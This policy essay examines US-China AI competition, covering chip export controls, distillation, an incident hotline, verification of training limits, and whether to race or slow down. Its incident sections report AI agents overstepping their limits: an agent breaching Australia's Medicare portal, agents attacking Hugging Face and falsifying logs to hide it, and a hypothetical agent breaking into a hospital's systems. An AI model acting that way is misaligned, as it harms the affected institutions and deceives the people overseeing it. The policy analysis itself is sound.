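The United States loosened its export rules in 2025 for several reasons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave one when Nvidia regained permission to sell the H20. He said the United States wanted to sell China enough to make its developers dependent on American technology, but none of its best products, according to Dagens Næringsliv's *Nvidia-sjefen erstatter Musk som Kinas brobygger til USA*. This argument was harder to make for the H200, because that chip does more than six times as many operations a second as the H20.

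The rule on subsidiaries, which extended the restrictions on a blacklisted company to any business at least half owned by blacklisted companies, was a concession in trade talks. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) reports that Washington suspended it after negotiating with Beijing. A control that officials are willing to trade away is useful in negotiations, but it is a poor basis for a slowdown that depends on China staying behind.

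The controls have limited China's supply of chips. Huawei will produce only about 4 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, according to an analysis cited in Anthropic's May paper (reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*). Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. Yet China's lag has fluctuated since 2023 without lasting growth. The controls may have stopped China from catching up, but there is little sign that they have lengthened the US lead. Copying, efficient methods and chips in other countries could all explain why.

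### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

In the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips. Chinese companies could not legally buy the chips, but apparently they could rent time on them in a neighbouring country. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this to the 2023 US rules, which banned exports "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rules did not specify whether this covered a Malaysian data centre selling computing time to a Chinese company.

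On 16 November 2026 the government set out to close the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of compute to companies from China and other restricted countries. It also requires a licence for all shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. The rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad.

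"Large amounts" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The largest Chinese training run so far used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 750 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed would need about two years to perform that many. The threshold is therefore low enough to stop a Chinese company from training a frontier model abroad, but it still allows small experiments or serving a modest number of customers.

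Enforcement will be difficult. Data centres have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and a Chinese company could divide its work among several providers under different names. The rule counts linked data centres together, but someone still has to discover the links. Officials will judge licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so a later administration, or the same one during trade talks, could approve many of them. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

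The rule came four days after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had spent billions of dollars on Nvidia's chips. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed was helping Chinese customers get restricted chips. Later reports concerned Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive whom some American officials suspect of spying for China. Reuters could not verify the spying allegations, and the US attorney general said on 12 November that his department had reached no conclusion, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang*. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Megaspeed denies sending restricted chips to China.

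The spying allegations matter less for the American lead than where the chips went. The Information reported that the relationship had helped bring about at least $7.5 billion in chip sales to China. If that figure is right and each chip cost about $30,000, the sales came to about 250,000 chips, more than 300 times the new threshold.

American officials had suspected Megaspeed for at least a year without blocking it. According to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid China Chip Scandal*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted to blacklist the company for months, and accused Lutnick's Commerce Department of frustrating them. When Commerce issued the November rule, its own announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*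 (2026), described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. In this case, the government seems to have lacked the will to use its existing powers.

### The dispute over distillation

Chip controls do not stop a Chinese developer from learning from an American model's answers. In September 2026 Anthropic described a campaign in which accounts linked to Alibaba had 151 million exchanges with its models. That was more than nine times as many as it had reported in February for three Chinese developers combined. The campaign concentrated on software engineering and long tasks, according to ChinaTalk. Most AI research is software work, so these are some of the abilities that Amodei worries about most.

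The American government has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models. China replied that the United States was trying to suppress Chinese companies and build a "monopoly of the AI industry". Both accusations could be true. Anthropic would lose customers to a cheap copy of its model, and Shultz calls distillation a commercial concern rather than a threat to national security. But if IFP is right that China gains six and a half months from distillation, then distillation also halves the time a slowdown could safely last.

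Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to detect people trying to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI reports that its testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent.

ChinaTalk describes the limits of these defences. A grey market in China resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, some of which also sell their customers' questions and the model's answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When a model writes software on a customer's computer, the customer has to see the code and the commands it runs. A Chinese developer can test that code, keep the parts that work, and train on them without seeing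 the model's reasoning.

If the defences work, the Chinese lag should grow over the next few releases, even without new chip controls. Tracking the lag would be the best available test of IFP's estimate, and American companies have reason to learn the result before they commit to a long slowdown.

### What it costs to protect the lead

Chip controls may encourage China to build an industry that no longer needs American chips. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure, saying they had given Chinese companies energy and government support. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent since the start of the Biden administration, according to TRT Global's *Kontrol ekspor AS atas chip AI ke China adalah 'kegagalan'*. Huang has a reason to oppose the controls, because Nvidia loses sales from them. Its market share would also have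 fallen even if Chinese chips had not improved, since the controls stopped it from selling its best chips in China. Huang may still be right over ten years, but Huawei is unlikely to grow from 4 per cent of Nvidia's capacity to anything comparable during a slowdown of one or two years.

Protecting the lead also strains relations with Beijing. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci accepts that Amodei's case for export controls may be sound. But he doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger", and suggests starting with what both countries stand to lose. Amodei's third step needs China's cooperation, while the measures that protect the lead are meant to weaken China. In September, with most of the controls in place, the two governments did agree on a hotline for reporting AI incidents,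 so controls don't rule out all cooperation. A joint slowdown would be much harder for Beijing to accept, because China would have to stay in second place for as long as it lasted.

The controls could also make China more willing to take risks. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. China might cut safety testing to catch up, or put more effort into stealing models. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, argues that a China that no longer depended on the American economy would have less to lose from invading Taiwan, so he recommends restricting only the technology that threatens American security.

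Critics on the other side, such as Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, think that any slowdown would help China. They are partly right, since each month of American delay shortens the lead by a month if China keeps its pace. Amodei's plan would give up some of the lead but limit how much. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what researchers could do with seven months and how much a small lead matters.

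A shrinking lead is also dangerous in itself. In the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, the closer a hostile rival gets, the fewer precautions the leader can take without losing the race. American developers would therefore find it hardest to stay careful in the last months of a slowdown, when their models would also be more capable than at the start. They would need to end the slowdown while they still led by several months, unless China had joined it by then.

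## Can the two governments agree on limits that can be checked?

A slowdown of more than a few months would need China to join in, and neither government would trust the other to comply without checks. By December 2026 they had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and had twice agreed that people should control certain military decisions, but they had not agreed to any limit that either could check. The technical work on checking is further along than the diplomacy, at least for limits on large data centres.

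### From Geneva to Beijing

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden authorised the first official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans wanted to discuss AI escaping human control, but that the Chinese side treated this risk as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

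The delegations were also badly matched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had once used climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised discussion of risk. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the talks modest.

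Biden and Xi reached one agreement, in Lima in November 2024. The White House said they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China had never said so before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

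The Lima wording covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons, so AI could still sort the radar warnings that a president sees before making it. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and recommends that the two countries identify red lines both can accept.

The talks then lapsed. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue them but found little interest. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post behind it survived the change of government. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that May to start a government dialogue on AI, as Zhu (2026) reported in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*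 for China's state-run China Daily. David Sacks, who left his job as Trump's AI czar that month, supported talking but expected the results to be "a little bit limited", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*.

### What each side says it agreed to

Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took charge of the new dialogue for the United States and met Vice Premier He Lifeng to set it up. Both men also handle trade, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September discussions as part of "consultations on economic and trade issues". The two sides are now better matched than in Geneva, but they can also more easily bargain over AI safety and tariffs together. Washington had already suspended one export control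 in trade talks.

After Xi visited Washington in late September, the White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The "next exchange" would take place by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel.

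They described the rest of the conversation differently. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and later told reporters that China wanted to halt American progress, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The White House said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the wording the American side used.

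Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day, Bessent said on television that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Rediff (2026) reported this alongside an account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Rediff's summary of Xinhua's account does not mention weapons.

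No written statement from the meeting included the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work. Bessent described two standards, one covering "any military decisions" and a looser one covering "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target might break the first without breaking the second. In September the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd (2026) in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, so American commanders will soon need to know which standard applies.

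On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by the end of the month. Officials may have met quietly, or they may have counted the leaders' meeting as the exchange Bessent expected.

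### What the incident channel still lacks

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers during an internal test. The channel can help only if the company notices and tells the US government, American officials then judge the break-in serious enough to report, and someone explains to Chinese officials how to stop it without revealing too much about the model. Technology analyst Paul Triolo described these needs to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Public information suggests that most of them are unmet.

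| Need | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must report incidents | California's law, and New York's from January 2027; a federal demand with no known penalty | A four-hour rule for network incidents, which may not cover an AI escape that does no damage |
| A threshold for alerting the other country | None announced | None announced |
| Technical staff for the channel | Experts at CAISI, but no announced role | Experts at state institutes, but no announced role |
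| Rules to protect secrets | None announced | None announced |

The accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September does not fill the gap in reporting. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the companies say what each "should" do, but nothing legally compels them. Australia waited about three months to hear that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal, and a hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have shortened that wait if OpenAI had told neither government. A company can also be wrong about what happened. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, nearly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs.

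Experts disagree about which AI incidents should trigger an alert. Triolo suggests alerting the other country when an autonomous agent gets into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce more alerts, many about trivial events, but with Chan's the first alert might come only after patients had been hurt. The governments could use both, with technical staff exchanging routine notices and senior officials handling serious harm. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

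Secrecy may be the hardest problem. An American official who explains exactly how an agent got into the hospital may reveal a software flaw that Chinese spies could use elsewhere. A first message could give only the time, the affected systems and the way to cut the agent off. That might be enough to protect the patients, though Beijing would want to know more before it believed the break-in was an accident.

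AI Safety in China summarises a Tsinghua scholar's warning that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. A country could also mistake a deliberate attack for an accident if the attacking government used the channel to call it one. That excuse would be more believable if the government promptly sent instructions for stopping the attack, since a real attacker would not want it to stop.

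The channel also can't do much about open-weight models. If a criminal in a third country uses a Chinese model to attack an American bank, officials in Beijing may know nothing about it. American models caused several of the best-documented incidents of 2026, although Bessent said in November that any AI-based attack comes from "the Chinese models". American officials will therefore have to be willing to report incidents as well as receive reports.

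### Which agreements are easiest to check

Some agreements need almost no inspection, while others would require one country to look inside the other's most secret projects. This is a rough ranking, from easiest to hardest:

| Agreement | What the other side would have to check |
|---|---|
| Share methods for testing models | Whether the tests work, by running them |
| Report serious incidents | Whether known incidents match the reports it received |
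| Register large data centres | Whether there are any unregistered ones |
| Limit the size of training runs | What the chips in each data centre are doing |
| Limit research on better AI | What researchers and their AI agents are working on |
| Keep humans in control of military AI | How secret weapons and command systems work |

The two agreements on human control, in Lima and Shenzhen, belong in the last row. They can still be useful because no leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war, so each side has its own reason to comply. That reason is weaker for conventional weapons, where a faster machine might win a battle.

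Most Chinese and American specialists recommend starting at the top. The Tsinghua scholar calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggests exchanges on safety testing, exercises based on possible AI accidents, and shared terminology. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, also argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. IFP wants the US government to use the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying later agreements, even if it never needs them.

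Others think the danger is too great for small steps. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but let people keep using today's safe AI applications. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a treaty that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

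*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a middle option in which the two countries agree in advance on warning signs and enforceable brakes. This avoids an argument about whether to slow down today, but each country would still need to know whether the other had seen a warning sign and whether it had actually slowed down.

### How to check a limit on training

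Imagine that the two governments ban training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure in China's draft export rules. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its rated speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so:

chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × length of run in seconds)

A company that wanted to finish in three months would need about 32,000 chips. With cooling and other equipment, these might draw 45 megawatts, enough for more than 35,000 American homes. Inspectors could look for such a project in four main ways.

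**Counting chips.** Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start with factory and sales records and then trace where the chips went. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods the United States could introduce within about a year to check where a chip is, who is using it and for what purpose. Avellar and Grunewald designed the methods for export controls but think they could also help monitor an international agreement.

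A chip's location can be checked by sending it a coded question from a computer in a known place and timing the answer. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in another device that answers instead. Counting would also miss chips that smugglers had already moved. If Megaspeed did divert some 250,000 chips to Chinese customers, those would be enough for nearly eight of these training runs at once. Washington would also need access to records from China's own chip factories.

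One way to check limits on AI training is to monitor the power that data centres use. Satellites can see large data centres, their cooling equipment and their power lines. *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, cites Epoch AI's public data on large sites. But electricity use only shows that the chips are busy. Answering customers' questions also uses a lot of power, and a company could hide a training run among such work.

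A cheat could use less power by training more slowly. Over two years, the same training run would need only about 4,000 chips and less than six megawatts. The resulting model might be the best in the world under a ban that everyone else obeyed, although in today's race it would be out of date before it was finished.

Inspectors could visit data centres to compare the chips there with the company's declaration and see how they are connected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic and surprise visits as possible with current technology. But these visits need a lot of staff and show only what is happening that day, and inspectors can't visit a site they don't know about. The most demanding form of audit would include destroying sample chips to examine them and monitoring for active deception. The researchers who proposed it consider it not yet feasible.

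**Keeping records in hardware.** Chips or nearby equipment could regularly record a short fingerprint of the model as it trains. Inspectors would pick parts of the training at random, repeat them and see whether the fingerprints match. If a share f of the records is false and inspectors repeat n parts, then:

chance of finding a false record = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the records were false, repeating 60 parts would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The method works only if nobody can tamper with the recorder, and undeclared chips would leave no records. Each country would also worry that the other's equipment was spying on it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any.

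Each method is therefore weak on its own but stronger when combined with the others. A company that hid its chips from the sales records would still need electricity to run them, and one that hid a training run inside a legitimate data centre would have to falsify records there.

All four methods will become harder to use over time. If better algorithms continue to cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, in three years a model as capable as the one in this example would need only about 1,200 H100s for three months. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to watch many smaller data centres.

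Inspectors would also have to detect violations quickly. An inspector who comes every six months could miss a three-month training run. Even if the inspector found evidence afterwards, the company would already have the model and could copy it to another site. The United States has a lead of only four to ten months, so it could not wait long to discover that China was cheating.

### Why limits on research are harder

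*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a June 2026 paper, explores how governments might check limits on research as well as on large training runs. Research is harder to monitor because testing a new idea may take only small experiments, and a researcher can carry the idea to another laboratory without taking any files. Inspectors might have to read internal messages or interview staff, which no company would want a rival government to do.

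This complicates Dario Amodei's proposed speed limits on AI that improves itself. A limit on training runs would slow self-improvement indirectly, because companies eventually have to train the improved model. It would not stop thousands of AI agents from searching for better methods in the meantime. That search would use a lot of compute, so inspectors might notice the chips, but they would have trouble telling the search from ordinary programming.

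### What nuclear inspections can teach

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the closest precedent. Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and let its inspectors check those declarations. The inspectors compare a plant's records with what they count and measure, use cameras and seals between visits, and take samples that can reveal undeclared work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that researchers often cite this system as a model.

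Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are hard to make, come from relatively few plants and can be counted, which makes limits on them easier to check. The IAEA treats roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one bomb. An AI agreement could set a similar threshold for chips.

But that number would keep falling as algorithms improved, whereas the amount of uranium in a simple bomb has changed much less. Uranium also leaves physical traces, while a finished training run leaves mostly files that somebody can delete or copy. Millions of chips do harmless commercial work every day, so inspectors would have to examine far more legitimate activity than they do in the nuclear industry.

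The largest difference is political. The IAEA's strictest rules apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, let the agency inspect only selected civilian sites. An AI agreement would require them to accept from each other the kind of scrutiny they have mostly asked of weaker countries.

### Is the obstacle technology or politics?

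Sacks's main objection is that China probably wouldn't agree to limits. He wrote in September that China was "very unlikely to join a global agreement", according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that China would "race ahead" if America paused. He may be right, but inspection is meant for a country that might cheat. If China refused to accept inspectors, the United States would find out before slowing down.

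Trump's claim that China wants to stop American progress suggests that Beijing might welcome a limit, but China could want limits on the United States without accepting any itself. The Geneva talks give little reason for optimism, though they took place before Mythos and the incidents of 2026. Chang Jun Yan, a military scholar in Singapore, still called a deal on AI "next to impossible", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*.

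Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the security company Gladstone AI, make a more technical objection. Jeremie Harris told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that nobody today has the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped. He thinks a treaty has no chance, because the Senate would have to approve it. He expects Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after an AI accident that kills many people, and wants the United States to have the tools ready by then.

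Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues more hopefully that governments can verify rules on AI development without naively trusting each other. The two views are closer than they look. Inspectors could visit declared data centres today, but they could not confidently rule out a small hidden project or check what every chip was doing. The claim that verification is impossible is therefore too strong for a register of large data centres, though about right, for now, for a ban on AI research.

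Public opinion may be less of an obstacle than the Senate. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, though they might still not accept Chinese inspectors in Virginia.

### Global rules and the Manchester Compact

After the Shenzhen summit, Trump told reporters that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety. At the summit he also opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two statements are consistent if he wants a deal with Xi but no new international regulator, though he has not said what the deal would contain. In September a White House official said Washington would press the G20, a group of large economies, not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*).

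Britain wants to use the same group to reach a broader agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which his government will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. According to the prime minister's office, it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and uses that benefit the public. Burnham wants countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Xi has used very similar words, so China might sign a statement of principle without much difficulty.

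The independent checks will be harder to agree on. Countries could avoid Trump's objection to new bodies by using the testers they already have, such as Britain's AISI and America's CAISI. IFP recommends that national institutes develop verification methods together. But the US government has already asked American companies to delay giving AISI their new models, and it will be much more reluctant to share them with China.

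The United States will host this year's G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AI is one of three main subjects, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. Trump says Xi will attend (Argumenty i Fakty, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). The two leaders could use the meeting to name the offices that will run the incident channel and say what those offices must report. Neither step would require inspectors or slow either country's AI development.

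## How should policymakers weigh the race against safety?

Nothing that Washington and Beijing have agreed so far slows AI down, so each government still has to decide for itself how much speed to give up for safety. One simple test compares the two main dangers by how likely and how bad each would be. Slowing down is worth it when:

fall in chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe > rise in chance of a rival's lead × cost of that lead

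Suppose slowing American AI would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points but raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 10. Slowing would then be worth it only if a catastrophe would be more than five times as bad as a Chinese lead. Policymakers will easily accept that if they are comparing human extinction with lost exports, but not if they are comparing an expensive cyberattack with permanent foreign domination.

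### How the answer changes

The break-even figure is very sensitive to both probabilities. If slowing cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, a catastrophe would have to be 100 times as bad as a Chinese lead to justify slowing. If slowing cut that chance by 2 points and raised the chance of a Chinese lead by 1, it would be worth it even if both outcomes were equally bad.

The case for slowing AI development depends on how much a delay would reduce the danger, which is different from how large the danger is. An official who sees a 3 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and thinks an extra year of research would remove most of that risk, has a good reason to slow down, while one who puts the chance at 50 per cent but thinks the year wouldn't help has none. Expert surveys that measure only the total risk therefore leave out the estimate policymakers most need.

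Governments can also apply the test to each extra month of testing. While the United States leads by seven months, one extra month would barely raise the chance of a Chinese lead, but a seventh would raise it a lot. Amodei's plan to limit a slowdown by the size of the lead follows this reasoning. The best answer may be to slow down a little, an option people can easily overlook when they argue about whether to race or stop.

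How much a rival's lead matters depends on what the rival could do with it. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the contest as a "diffusion marathon", and on that view a few months of Chinese leadership would do the United States little harm. Delaying AI development would also postpone any benefits it brings to medicine and economic growth.

### When a Chinese victory is also a safety risk

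China could build superintelligence first and then lose control of it, but the simple test treats a catastrophe and a Chinese lead as separate events. Suppose that at full speed the United States has an 80 per cent chance of building superintelligence first, and a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it does. Slowing down cuts the first chance to 70 per cent and the second to 8 per cent. These are the same 10-point and 2-point changes as before, but the result now depends on how careful China is.

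| Chance that China loses control if it wins | Total chance of catastrophe at full speed | Total if America slows | How many times worse than a safe Chinese win a catastrophe must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 6.4 |
| 20% | 12.0% | 11.6% | 20 |
| 25% | 13.0% | 13.1% | Slowing never pays |
| 20%, falling to 10% if America slows | 12.0% | 8.6% | 3.2 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate when slowing down helps. Slowing down unilaterally is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe if a much more careless country is then likely to win, but a good way if the rival responds by taking more care. Sharing safety methods could also reduce the risk without a slowdown. In the table's example, if American researchers could halve China's 20 per cent risk this way, the total risk at full speed would fall from 12 to 10 per cent, five times the reduction America would achieve by slowing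 down while China's risk stayed at 20 per cent.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out a fuller version of this comparison. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a winner that paused has none, but pausing makes a state less likely to win. Their formulas give these break-even figures, converted to show how many times worse than a rival's safe win a catastrophe must be before pausing pays:

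| Situation | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The two states are level | 2.6 | 9.9 |
| A state with a modest lead | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| The state behind it | 3.8 | 14.4 |
| Level, with twice as much uncertainty about who will win | 1.8 | 3.2 |

Here a "modest lead" means the leader has a 73 per cent chance of winning if both states race or both pause. The leader has more reason to pause than the state behind it. If both thought a catastrophe five times as bad as losing, each would do whatever the other did, so the outcome would depend on trust. If both thought it only three times as bad, the state behind would race whatever the leader did, and the leader would then race too.

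Roussel and his co-authors favor pausing by assuming that it removes all the risk. A pause that removed only half the risk, with the same loss of speed, would need higher figures to justify it. Two of the co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Still, anyone can change the model's inputs, and the model refutes the common claim that a self-interested country must always race.

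### The case for full speed

President Trump argues that losing the race would be very damaging and that slowing down would bring almost no benefit. He has called the companies' fears a hoax, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his claim that "[w]e are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." If slowing down would not prevent any harm, even a small chance of losing the lead would be a good reason to keep going. But his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June because of their hacking risk, so some of his officials evidently think caution can prevent at least one kind of harm.

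*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents a better argument for speed, then disputes it. Safety researchers may need to study very capable models, and use their help, to learn how to control them. If so, slowing AI would also slow safety research, and would reduce the chance of catastrophe only slightly.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the pace of AI, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models. Much safety research also consists of testing for dangerous behaviour, which helps little if a developer is too rushed to stop when a model fails. And even a perfectly obedient AI could start a war or help a dictator, so technical research alone cannot remove all the danger. These are good reasons to expect some benefit from slowing down, but they don't show how large it would be.

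The risks leaders accept show how bad they think a catastrophe would be. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, would not accept more than about a three-in-a-million chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more. An official who accepted a 10 per cent risk of extinction to avoid certain defeat by China would be treating extinction as no more than ten times as bad as defeat. If Compton had thought that stopping work on the bomb would raise the chance of a Nazi victory by 10 percentage points, his limit would have implied that igniting the atmosphere was more than 30,000 times as bad as a Nazi victory.

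### Preventing a race by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues against a sprint for superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Schmidt chaired the American commission on AI that reported in 2021. Wang had taken out his newspaper advertisement about winning the "AI War" less than two months before the paper came out. The three think that if one country tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. They expect this threat to stop any country from trying, and they call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

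They assume that a rival's lead and losing control of AI would both be intolerable, and they hope the threat of sabotage makes both less likely. They also want the two countries to talk to each other and to put data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Critics doubt that governments could see enough of a rival's progress to make this work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two possible mistakes. The United States might attack China for stockpiling chips meant for an ordinary cloud service, or it might miss a new algorithm that needed few chips and let China win. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though the company was not running anything like a secret weapons project. Spies who watch a rival's progress could also steal its methods and speed up their own country's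 work.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies a related condition, that there must be some level of progress that a rival can both detect and stop in time. AI development needs less compute each year, which makes this harder, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that sabotage could slow AI but not stop it permanently. If AI also helped data centres resist hackers, missiles would be the only way left to sabotage them. A government that expected sabotage would also be quicker to mistake a rival's runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack.

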